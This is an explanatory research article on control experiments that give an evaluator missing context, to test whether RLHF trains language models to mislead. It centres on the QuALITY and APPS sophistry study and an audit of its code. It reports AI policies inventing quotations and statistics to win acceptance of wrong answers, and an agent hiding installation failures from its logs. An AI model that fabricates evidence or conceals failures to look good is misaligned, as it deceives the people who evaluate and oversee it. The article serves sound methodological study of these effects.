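# Retraining with an informed evaluator as a control in experiments on misleading AI models

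## How an evaluator's missing information can train a model to mislead

Retraining with an informed evaluator is a control experiment for studies of whether training teaches language models to mislead. In these studies, a model produces answers, an evaluator (a person or a program) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some studies report that the trained model was better at getting wrong answers accepted. This may reflect something general about training on ratings, or a gap in what the evaluator knew. An evaluator without the source text, tool output, earlier dialogue or reference answer often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. To separate these explanations, the experimenter gives the evaluator the missing information, trains the model again from the same starting point with the same prompts and algorithm, and compares the two runs. If evaluators accept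 more wrong answers after the uninformed run but not after the informed one, the missing information caused the effect. If the effect appears in both runs, missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

This question is the subject of a published dispute. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reported the effect on questions about stories. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the model scoring the answers had never seen the stories.

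In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people to rate videos of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) reports that the raters sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and their approval reinforced the wrong movement. The experimenters fixed this without changing the learning method, by adding visual cues so that raters could judge depth (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*).

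### Policies, evaluators and two kinds of reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output. The evaluator is whatever scores the outputs the policy produces. After each round of scoring, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores derive from human judgments. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers that people wrote. They then show annotators pairs of outputs for the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, a network that predicts those choices by giving each output a number. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that annotators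 prefer output A to output B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when A's reward is higher by 1. Finally, developers train the policy, the model that produces the outputs, to get high scores from the reward model, which can score far more outputs than people could read.

Many experiments replace the annotators or the reward model with an LLM judge, a second language model prompted with grading instructions. This doesn't change the information problem. A judge whose prompt leaves out the story has to grade the argument on how it sounds, as a person who had not read the story would. A reward model trained on the ratings of such people learns to predict what they like.

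The algorithms differ in how they use the scores. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the expected reward while limiting how far each update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model.

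The training reward is the number a training algorithm increases, and the true reward is the score that reflects whether the outputs are actually correct. Reward hacking means raising the training reward without raising the true reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) use a narrower definition for evaluators that only accept or reject, in which the acceptance rate rises between two points in training while correctness falls. They assume that the evaluator never rejects a correct output, so correct outputs make up p(1 − q) of the total, where p is the acceptance rate and q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose training raises p from 60% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 50%. The training reward rises by a third, but correctness falls from 48% to 40%.

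The training log alone cannot reveal whether the evaluator is accepting wrong outputs. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two hypothetical worlds with the same evaluator, one in which every output it accepts is right and one in which some are wrong. The scores are identical in both worlds, so the updates and logs are too, down to the gradients. A monitor that reads only the log must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both. For the same reason, no correction computed from the log alone, including the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers. These are worst-case results. A monitor with knowledge of the subject can do better, but that knowledge of correctness comes from outside the log, as it does in the informed run.

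### The same gain in correctness under two evaluators

Suppose a policy answers questions about a story and argues for each answer, but the evaluator cannot see the story. The evaluator accepts 80% of outputs with a persuasive argument and 50% of those with a weak one. Because it cannot check the answers, these rates are the same for right and wrong answers. If a is the share of outputs with a persuasive argument, the expected training reward is 0.50 + 0.30a, which increases with a regardless of how many answers are correct.

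Now suppose the evaluator can read the story and accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, however well the policy argues. If c is the share of answers that are right, the expected reward is 0.10 + 0.80c, so arguing more persuasively no longer increases it.

| Policy | Right answers | Persuasive arguments | Reward, uninformed evaluator | Reward, informed evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
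| At the start | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After learning to be right | 90% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| After learning to persuade | 50% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When the evaluator doesn't have the story, going from 50% to 90% correct adds nothing to the policy's reward, while learning to persuade adds 0.30. When the evaluator has the story, the same gain in correctness adds 0.32 and persuasion adds nothing. The policy that learned to persuade also meets the definition of misleading behaviour, because it raised the uninformed evaluator's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts) from 50% to 80% with no gain in correctness. The calculation doesn't assume that the policy intends this or knows which of its answers are wrong.

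The uninformed evaluator does not lower a policy's reward when persuasion reduces accuracy. A policy that always argues persuasively but is right only 40% of the time still gets a reward of 0.80 from it. The informed evaluator would give that policy 0.42, less than it gave at the start.

The example leaves out the fact that true answers are often easier to argue for, so an evaluator that responds only to persuasion may reward correctness by accident. Suppose the policy finds a persuasive argument for 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A right answer then earns 0.71 on average and a wrong one 0.62, so going from 50% to 90% correct raises the average reward by about 0.04. This incentive is small, and it disappears if the policy learns to argue persuasively for every answer, because right and wrong answers then both earn 0.80.

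### What the evaluator believes and what is true

Lang, Foote and colleagues built a general model of this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). A policy π acts in an environment and produces a sequence of events s. The return G(s) is the total reward the evaluator would assign to that sequence if it knew everything. The true objective J(π) is the average of G(s) over the sequences that π produces.

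The evaluator does not see s. It sees an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)): a probability for each course of events s′ that might lie behind the log. It values the log at the expected return under that belief, which gives the observation return and the objective that goes with it:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all s′

J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs(s) over the events that π produces

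G measures how good the events are, and G_obs measures how good they look to the evaluator. The evaluator compares pairs of logs by the Bradley–Terry rule, using G_obs. Because σ is invertible, a learning system with unlimited comparisons can recover the differences in G_obs from the choice frequencies, and therefore G_obs itself up to a constant. Standard RLHF treats G_obs as the true return and searches for the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues note that DPO gives the same result.

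Two separate errors measure the evaluator's misjudgement in each direction. The overestimation error E⁺(s) is max(G_obs(s) − G(s), 0), and the underestimation error E⁻(s) is max(G(s) − G_obs(s), 0). Averaging these over a policy's behaviour gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). When a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, E⁺(π) is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted. Dividing it by the share of outputs that are wrong gives the false-positive rate.

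A policy shows deceptive inflation if the evaluator overrates it more than a reference policy (higher E⁺) and it also looks better to the evaluator (higher J_obs). It shows overjustification if the evaluator underrates it less than the reference policy (lower E⁻) but it does worse work (lower J). For example, an agent is overjustifying if it does a job less well because it spends effort on proving that it did the job.

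Theorem 4.5 in the paper assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Take a policy π* that is optimal by J but not by J_obs, and a policy π_obs that is optimal by J_obs but not by J. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation relative to π*, or overjustification, or both. The proof is short. From the definitions, every policy satisfies

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Going from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J grows. Since this difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, E⁺ must rise, E⁻ must fall, or both. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

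The story example satisfies the identity. At the start, the uninformed reward and the true reward are both 0.50, and E⁺ and E⁻ both average 0.25. After the policy has learned to persuade, the uninformed reward is 0.80 and the true reward is still 0.50. E⁺ has risen to 0.40 and E⁻ has fallen to 0.10, so their difference is 0.30, which equals the gap between the two rewards. This is deceptive inflation relative to the starting policy, but not overjustification, because the true reward has not fallen.

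### The hidden installation error

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the CUDA installation, so that the log doesn't show a failure. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so they subtract a further r. When the log has no line about CUDA, the evaluator assigns probability p_hide to the agent having hidden a failure, and the remaining probability to it having stopped after the drivers.

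Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, with r = 1 and p_hide = 0.5. An agent that logs everything gets 11 or −4 with equal probability, for an average of 3.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly. An agent that suppresses errors does worse, getting 11 or −5 for an average of 3.0. But its failures leave a silent log, which the evaluator considers equally likely to mean a hidden failure at −5 or an early stop at 1, for an expected value of −2. The evaluator therefore estimates the error-hiding agent's average at 4.5, which is 1.5 too high, and RLHF selects that agent over the one that logs everything.

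An evaluator's suspicion can change this, because hiding looks better than honest logging only while p_hide is below 5/(5 + r), which is five sixths here. Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices and computed the best policy for each model. The behaviour switched where the formula predicts.

A suspicious evaluator creates a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and p_hide is 0.9. The best course is to install the drivers and stop, which has a true value of 1. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the evaluator now values at −4.4. A fully logged attempt at CUDA has a true value of −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly, so RLHF trains the agent to make the attempt. The agent tries an installation that will probably fail because trying openly is the only way to show that it is hiding nothing. This behavior is called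 overjustification, and it results from the same gap in the log.

### When the gap closes

If the evaluator sees the events and believes what it sees, B puts all its weight on what happened. G_obs then equals G, both errors are zero for every course of events, and J_obs equals J. In the first installation example, the evaluator now counts the hidden failure at its real value of −5, so the agent that suppresses errors scores its true value of 3.0, and honest logging scores higher, at 3.5. The informed run tests the prediction that supplying the missing information, with everything else held fixed, should remove the reward for looking better than one is.

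The evaluator needs only enough information to tell apart outcomes of different value. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, but both outcomes have a value of 11, so confusing them does no harm. For a question about a story, enough information could be the story or just the correct answer.

Cleverer judging cannot always make up for the evaluator's missing information. Lang and colleagues construct a small case with three actions, two of which end in states that look identical to the evaluator. Whatever rule the evaluator uses to choose between observations, it has to treat those two states alike, so every policy that RLHF can produce is worse than the best one.

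The researchers also tried correcting the learning system itself, by telling it what the simulated evaluator would believe after seeing each log. This recovered the best policy in three of four test cases. It failed in the first installation example because the evaluator's choices were consistent with more than one possible goal, and some of those goals reward suppressing the errors.

In a third variant, the evaluator is an ideal Bayesian reasoner that already knows the policy. It can work out the policy's average return in advance, so J_obs equals J even if it observes nothing. The paper calls this variant unrealistic, and an evaluator that already knew how often the policy fails would have little need for the experiment.

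### Where real evaluators depart from the model

The equality of J_obs and J depends on both full observation and sound judgement, and real evaluators are limited in both. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not choose by the Bradley–Terry rule or compute expected returns. They defend assuming that people do as optimistic, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. Lang and Forré distinguish three difficulties: an evaluator may see only part of what happened; it may see everything but lack the competence to judge it, as with a long proof; or it may understand everything but be unable to turn its own values into a number. The informed run removes only the first difficulty. Misleading behaviour that survives the informed run therefore does not refute the theory, because an evaluator with all the facts can still judge badly.

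People also don't assign a probability to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré instead model evaluators as having beliefs about a few features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. This is closer to how a rater works and leads to the same kind of error. The original model also has a single evaluator with fixed values, whereas annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, as Liu and colleagues stress. Giving all of them the missing text does not make them agree, and a reward model fitted to their pooled choices may not match any of them.

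Two other assumptions in the model of Lang and colleagues matter more for language models. The first is that the evaluator's observations depend on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. A language model that argues for its answer writes much of what the evaluator observes, so it has more ways to influence the evaluator's beliefs than the installation agent had with a single switch. The second is that the policy sees the full state. If the policy is also missing the story, it cannot learn to answer correctly however well informed the evaluator is, and an experimenter who restores the story to both changes two things at once.

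Finally, the theorem compares optimal policies, and real training stops well short of an optimum. Whether a run drifts toward accepted errors depends on the route. Moya and colleagues treat training as smooth gradient ascent on the acceptance rate and show that q, the wrong share of accepted outputs, grows exactly when

(v_err − v_right) · (v_right − v_rej) + q · ‖v_err − v_right‖² > 0.

The vectors v_err, v_right and v_rej are the average directions in the policy's parameter space that make accepted errors, correct outputs and rejected outputs, respectively, more likely. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so it increases accepted errors more when they are already common. The first term can have either sign. It is negative if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also make accepted errors less likely. If it is negative enough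 to outweigh the second term, q falls even though the evaluator cannot tell accepted errors from correct outputs. Training with an uninformed evaluator can therefore produce misleading behaviour but does not always do so, and an experimenter has to find the effect in the uninformed run before using an informed run to test its cause.

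## Finding out what the evaluator and the policy could see

An informed run supplies information that the original run lacked, so the experimenter first has to find out what the evaluator or the policy could not see. The published description may not show this. Wen and colleagues released their study in 2024, and reviewers accepted it for ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll noticed the gap in its reward models' inputs only when they read the training code.

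### Two tasks and three training rewards

The study covers question answering and programming. The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles, designed so that skimming would not be enough. The question writers read each text in full, and for half of the questions, most people chose a wrong answer when they had only 45 seconds with the text. The texts average 5,159 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Wen and colleagues reduced the four answer options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy chooses an answer and argues for it.

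The programming problems come from APPS, where problems have an average of 34 unit tests. Each test runs a program on a given input and checks its output. The policy writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the tests.

The researchers used three training rewards, two of them for QuALITY:

- A task-specific reward model learned to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY texts. The verdicts came from an earlier experiment by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.
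- A general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose the better of two chatbots' replies.
- For APPS, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The two-test rule correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, while the verdicts of different people correlated at 0.63.

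The policies were Llama-2-7B for questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programs. The researchers fine-tuned both on examples of the task and then trained them with PPO.

### What the human evaluators accepted

To measure the effect on people, Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers for QuALITY and 10 students with programming experience for APPS. They sampled 250 questions from each dataset and had these evaluators judge the policy's outputs from before and after PPO. Evaluators had three minutes for an answer about a text and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know which version of the policy had produced an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts. An output counted as accepted if the evaluator stated more than 50% confidence in it, so "not sure" counted as a rejection.

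| Setting | Change in acceptance rate | Evaluation error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any setting. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after PPO, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

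Careless evaluators don't explain the result either. On QuALITY, people used the full three minutes for both versions of the policy. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one, and 90% on APPS.

Training changed the outputs themselves. The QuALITY policy made up evidence both before and after PPO, but before PPO the evidence was often irrelevant or contradicted the chosen answer. After PPO, the arguments were more consistent and the invented quotations and statistics more convincing. The trained programming policy wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, which evaluators found harder to read. One of its wrong programs passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only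 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

### Unintended and intended sophistry

Wen and colleagues call this effect U-Sophistry (unintended sophistry) and contrast it with I-Sophistry (intended sophistry). They count misleading behaviour as unintended if the rewards, fine-tuning data and prompts are all innocuous. They classify several earlier experiments as I-Sophistry, including ones where researchers prompted a model to deceive people, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, or built a flawed reward that steered a model toward flattery.

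Much of the paper's argument depends on this distinction. Wen and colleagues present their training as a standard RLHF pipeline, which would make their result evidence of what ordinary developers should expect. They also tried a probe, a small classifier run on a model's internal activations, that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write insecure code. It did little better than guessing on their own policy, and they concluded that researchers should not rely on artificially induced deception to test detection methods.

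A missing story is hard to place on either side of this distinction. A reward model that lacks the story can reward deception even if nobody intends it to, but developers who know that their reward model lacks text it needs would normally fix that before training. For the control experiment, how the missing story is classified matters less than whether the effect depends on the story being missing.

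### Reading the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* on 1 December 2025. It began as an attempt to extend the original study. They ran the published code on QuALITY with the general reward model and reproduced the training result, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

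They then noticed that each of their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original authors had published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from after fine-tuning but before PPO, and it already answered B 88.5% of the time. The original authors had not known about this bias.

Such behaviour can't be detected from an accuracy score alone. With two options and the right answers spread evenly between them, a policy that always answers B scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. The checkpoint was already skewed, so PPO did not create the habit. PPO did not remove the habit either, although an evaluator able to recognise right answers would have rewarded the policy more for abandoning it.

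This led the critics to the code that builds the prompts, where they found two gaps. The policy received only the beginning of each text, because the code cut it at 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens, so the longer texts needed some shortening, but that limit is 8.5 times the one in the code. The reward models received none of the text. The function that prepares the task-specific model's training data leaves it out, and so do the two functions that request scores from the reward models during PPO.

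| Stage of the QuALITY experiment | What the policy or evaluator received |
|---|---|
| Policy during PPO | Question, two answers, first 482 tokens of the text |
| Task-specific reward model, while learning to predict verdicts | Question, two answers, chosen answer and argument |
| General reward model, while learning to predict preferences | A Chatbot Arena prompt and two replies |
| Either reward model, while scoring the policy | Question, two answers, chosen answer and argument |
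| Human evaluators at the end | Question, two answers, chosen answer and argument, full text |

The general reward model shows why auditors have to check a reward model's training and its use separately. Its training examples contained the prompts users wrote, so nothing comparable to the story had been cut from them. The gap appeared only when the researchers used the model to score answers about texts it did not have, so an audit of its training data alone would have missed it.

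### How much a judge can do without the story

The first author told the critics that the reward model lacked the story because the human judges in the earlier debate experiment by Khan and colleagues had lacked it too. Khan and colleagues did withhold the story, to study how people might supervise a model that knows more than they do, but they gave the judges other help. In the main condition, two models argued for opposite answers, and a program marked which of their quotations matched the story exactly. Khan and colleagues told the judges to trust only those quotations.

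With this help, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and LLM judges 76%. With only the question and the two answers, human judges were right 60% of the time and LLM judges 48%. An LLM judge with the full text was right 92.5% of the time. Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer it has been assigned and the judge can question it. Human judges were right 78% of the time here and LLM judges 54%. When the researchers selected the consultant's arguments for persuasiveness, the LLM judge became less accurate.

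Much like the consultant, the QuALITY policy argued alone and was trained to produce arguments that the judge rated highly. Its reward model had no means of questioning it and no text for checking quotations. This may help explain why the trained policy invented evidence so freely. In the debate experiment, the marking program would have exposed a made-up quotation.

A reward model without the story could still learn some cues to the correct answer, because the wording of the options sometimes gives it away. The best model that Pang and colleagues trained on only the questions and options chose correctly among four options 43.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Human judges without the story were also right more than half the time. These cues are weak compared with what the text provides, but they make it slightly too strong to say, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll do, that such a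 reward model cannot learn to reward correct answers.

### Whether the shortened stories were enough

Cutting a text to its first 482 tokens does no harm if they contain the answer. To find out how often they did, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full text, the shortened text, the question and both answers. GPT-4o first had to argue from the full text which answer was right, and then decide whether the shortened text was enough to reach that answer unambiguously. It classified 88.6% of the shortened texts in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as insufficient.

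The first step was a sanity check. Given the full text, GPT-4o chose the right answer 95% of the time on the training set and 92% on the validation set, so it could understand the stories and the questions. This does not show that it judged sufficiency correctly, which is a different skill.

Other research has measured that skill directly. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. They labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, gave GPT-4o a similar prompt and found lower accuracy, between 59% and 88% depending on the dataset. GPT-4o generally did worse on questions whose answers had to be inferred. QuALITY has many questions of that kind, about motives,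 descriptions and interpretations.

Repeated runs can also disagree. In one of Jain and Garimella's examples, the question is how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour, and the context says that the band's earnings that year rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. A model judged this context sufficient in one run, but insufficient in another because the figure might include other income. Some of this disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "sufficient" rather than from the model. The word can mean that a reasonable reader would infer the answer or that the text states it outright. The word "unambiguously" in the critics' prompt favors the second, stricter reading.

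These error rates don't transfer directly to the QuALITY audit. GPT-4o had both versions of each text there and could see what the cut had removed, which should make the task easier. But suppose it was far too strict and wrongly failed 40% of the shortened texts that were in fact sufficient, while catching all the insufficient ones. If s is the true share of insufficient texts, then

s + 0.40 · (1 − s) = 0.886,

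which gives s = 0.81. If it also missed some insufficient texts, s would be higher still. The decimals in 88.6% deserve little trust, but it would take a very poor judge to overturn the conclusion that most of the shortened texts lacked the answer.

The same figures limit how much the policy could have improved. If 11.4% of the training questions were answerable and the policy guessed on the rest, its expected accuracy was at most 0.114 + 0.886 × 0.5, or about 56%. Clues in the answer options might add a few points. The critics put the original policy's accuracy at about 52% before PPO and 50% after it. Correctness therefore had very little room to rise in this task, yet Wen and colleagues had treated rising acceptance without rising correctness as a sign of misleading behaviour.

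### What the people saw, and what the paper disclosed

The human evaluators could read the story. Wen and colleagues describe giving them a reference passage with each question, and a screenshot of the evaluation page shows the text beside the policy's argument. The trained policy's arguments therefore misled people who could have checked the answers against the text, so a lack of access to it does not explain the rise in the false-positive rate.

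The evaluators had three minutes, which was not enough time to read a whole text. QuALITY texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words, and someone reading at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute would get through 750 words in that time. The evaluators therefore had to search for relevant passages, and a convincing argument with invented quotations could lead them to the wrong place or persuade them to stop looking.

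The audit therefore doesn't change the study's finding that people accepted more wrong answers after this training. It does weaken the study's other main claim, that ordinary RLHF was responsible, because the reward model couldn't check answers and the policy usually couldn't find them.

The critics also state that the paper never mentions these limits, which is not quite right for the reward model. An appendix table lists the inputs at each stage of training. Its entry for the task-specific reward model is "question, answer options, (answer, argument)", so a careful reader could have noticed that the passage was missing.

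However, the table is poor evidence of disclosure. It lists only the question and answer options as the policy's input during reinforcement learning, but the code shows that the policy also received the start of the text. A reader who assumed that the policy must have had the story would reasonably have taken the table as shorthand and assumed that the reward model had the story too. Neither the table nor the main description of the training mentions the cut at 482 tokens, so the criticism holds for the policy.

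### A smaller gap in the programming task

The APPS code also cuts problem descriptions and programs to 384 tokens each. To see how many descriptions were too long, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll added an end marker to each one, applied the cut and checked whether the marker was still there. They put the share of shortened descriptions at about 35% in their summary and roughly 30% in their detailed account, and don't explain the difference. They also found that some sample solutions in APPS exceed the limit for programs.

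A policy that sees only part of a problem may write a program for the wrong problem, and a tight limit on output could favour dense code, which is harder for people to read. The critics suggested both effects but tested neither. They would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the effect in APPS.

The shortened descriptions did not affect the APPS evaluator, which runs a program on tests and does not use the description, but it lacked about 32 of the average 34 tests. Wen and colleagues disclosed this restriction and justified it from their pilot study. An informed evaluator for APPS needs the full set of tests, and Wen and colleagues tried a reward based on that set. An informed evaluator for QuALITY needs the text or the right answer.

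### A procedure for other experiments

The same checks work for any experiment of this kind, and most of them cost far less than a training run.

1. List the inputs at four points: the policy during training, the reward model while it learns from ratings, the reward model or LLM judge while it scores the policy, and the evaluators who produce the final result. Take the list from the code and not from the paper. Published code can be incomplete (the APPS release lacks the fine-tuning stage), and in that case the authors may be the only source.

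2. Print some of the prompts exactly as the model receives them, after any shortening. Software often cuts long inputs without a warning. An end marker like the one in the APPS audit shows how many examples lose their last part.

3. Test whether each input is sufficient for its purpose. Label a sample by hand and decide beforehand whether a reasonable inference counts. An LLM can then label the rest if it agrees well enough with the sample. Jain and Garimella found that disagreement between runs levelled off after about four, so a single verdict per example is not enough.

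4. Have a capable model answer the questions with the full context, with the context that the policy or evaluator actually received, and with no context. The scores show how much the missing information was worth. The run with no context matters because models can remember a text or guess from the options. Jain and Garimella removed every question that GPT-4o could answer without its context, which eliminated more than half of the questions in two well-known datasets. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time even when the context was insufficient, so a right answer does not prove that the context contained it.

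5. Count how often the policy gives each possible answer, both before and after training. If one letter dominates, present the same questions with the options in the opposite order. A policy that has found the answer in the text will change its letter, while one that always answers B will now choose the option it rejected before.

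## Designing the informed run and reading its result

An audit may find several information gaps. In the QuALITY experiment, the reward models were given none of the story and the policy was given only its opening. A new run that gives both the full story can show that missing information mattered, but not whether the policy or the evaluator needed it. The experimenter therefore has to choose what information to restore and whether to give it to the policy, the evaluator, or both.

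### Choosing what to restore

An experimenter can usually supply the missing information in several forms, and each form changes something else about the reward too.

An answer-key reward closes the gap completely. A program compares the policy's answer with the correct one, or runs the full set of tests, and no judge is involved. But the policy's explanation then no longer affects the reward, so in the story task the policy would have no reason to argue persuasively, whatever the old judge knew. An answer key also removes errors of judgement, including those that a judge who had read the story would still have made. If misleading behaviour vanishes under an answer key, the judge's scores were responsible for it, but the reason could be the judge's ignorance, its preference for confident prose, or both. In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, a reward based on all the tests is more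 accurate than the two-test rule but less like a human evaluator. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.49, compared with 0.59 for the two-test rule.

Showing the same judge the correct answer changes less. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer trivia questions or abstain. They gave one of their judges the same prompt with and without a line stating the reference answer. Even this line makes the judge compare two answers instead of judging plausibility, so it may accept a different share of outputs. In a task with arguments, the line would not help the judge spot an invented quotation.

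An evaluator who has the source text can check quotations as well as answers. But the text is long, so an LLM judge may overlook the relevant passage and a person may run out of time. Prompt length alone can also shift an LLM judge's verdicts. A simple check for this is to give the uninformed judge an unrelated story of the same length.

A tool record lists the commands an agent ran and what they returned. It helps only if the agent cannot edit it, since the agent in the installation example hid its failures by suppressing error messages. The record also exposes the agent's methods, so the evaluator may start to reward a tidy procedure along with a correct result. The full dialogue shows the evaluator what the user asked for, but it also includes the user's opinions and the policy's earlier attempts at persuasion, which may sway the evaluator. A later outcome, such as whether the advice worked,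 provides evidence that nobody had when the policy answered, but outcomes depend partly on luck, so the reward becomes noisier.

The best way to test whether missing information caused an effect is usually to give the evaluator the least additional information it needs to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Before training, the experimenter can have the evaluator grade a sample of the starting policy's outputs with and without this information. If the information hardly improves its verdicts, an informed run would not test whether missing information caused the effect. An answer-key run is a useful supplement. If misleading behaviour persists when the evaluator has the reference but disappears when it has the answer key, the problem is in how the evaluator weighs what it reads.

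### Four runs for two gaps

When both the policy and the evaluator lack context, crossing the two gaps gives four training runs.

| | Evaluator lacks the story | Evaluator has the story |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy has the shortened story** | Neither restored (the original run) | Evaluator only |
| **Policy has the full story** | Policy only | Both restored |

If neither the policy nor the evaluator has the story, persuasion is the main way to raise the reward. If only the evaluator has it, persuasion raises the reward less, but accuracy has little room to improve because the policy is still mostly guessing. If only the policy has it, the policy can find right answers but isn't directly rewarded for them. This run is the closest to the situation Khan and colleagues wanted to study, in which a model knows more than the people who supervise it. Accuracy might still improve somewhat if true answers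 are easier to argue for. If both have the story, the policy can find right answers and the evaluator can reward them.

Comparing only the original and fully restored runs cannot show which restoration mattered. Suppose the false-positive rate rises by 25 points in the original run and by 7 points when both have the story. Four explanations fit those two numbers, and distinguishing them requires the two middle runs, where only one has the story.

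| What drives the extra 18 points | Neither restored | Evaluator only | Policy only | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's gap | +25 | +7 | +25 | +7 |
| The policy's gap | +25 | +25 | +7 | +7 |
| The two gaps in combination, so closing either is enough | +25 | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Each gap by itself, so both must be closed | +25 | +25 | +25 | +7 |

The gap in what the policy can see may well matter, since a policy that cannot find the answer can improve only its argument. The re-run by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll restored the story to both the policy and the evaluator and also changed the base model and prompts, so it could not separate the effects of the two gaps.

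Four cells with five seeds each require twenty training runs, which many research groups cannot afford. A group with money for two cells should choose both from the same row, so that only the evaluator's context differs. The upper row tests whether the evaluator's gap produced the published result. The lower row is better for predicting the results of ordinary training, where developers normally give the policy its full input, and it is the only row in which accuracy has much room to rise.

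### What to hold fixed

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used a design close to this one, training a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems under two different rewards. In one arm, a program earned its reward by passing the problem's original tests, usually about three. In the other, it had to pass about a hundred extra tests. Both arms used the same problems, five random seeds, training settings and 400 training steps, and Zhang scored both on unseen problems with the extra tests.

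Even this comparison changed more than the amount of information. The extra tests replaced the original ones, and for 313 of the dataset's 378 problems the two sets shared no tests. The stricter reward therefore lacked some checks that the weaker one had. For a cleaner contrast, the informed evaluator should keep everything the uninformed one had and also receive the missing context.

Apart from that context, the two runs should share:

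- the starting checkpoint, including any fine-tuning before reinforcement learning;
- the policy's prompts and the limits on the length of its inputs and outputs;
- the training questions and their order;
- the optimiser and its settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty for drifting from the starting model;
- the number of steps and the rule for choosing the final checkpoint, since picking each run's best one favours the run that fluctuates more;
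- the evaluator's strictness, which the experimenter can match by having both evaluators accept the same share of the starting policy's outputs;
- the list of random seeds.

Settings that suit one reward may not suit the other. Tuning them only on the informed run would give that run an unfair advantage, and keeping the settings from the original study may put it at a disadvantage. Yue and Vance used a single recipe for nearly all of their 814 main runs. If tuning is unavoidable, as it was for Chandna, Fluri and Carroll after they changed the model, each arm should get the same number of tuning trials before the final runs begin.

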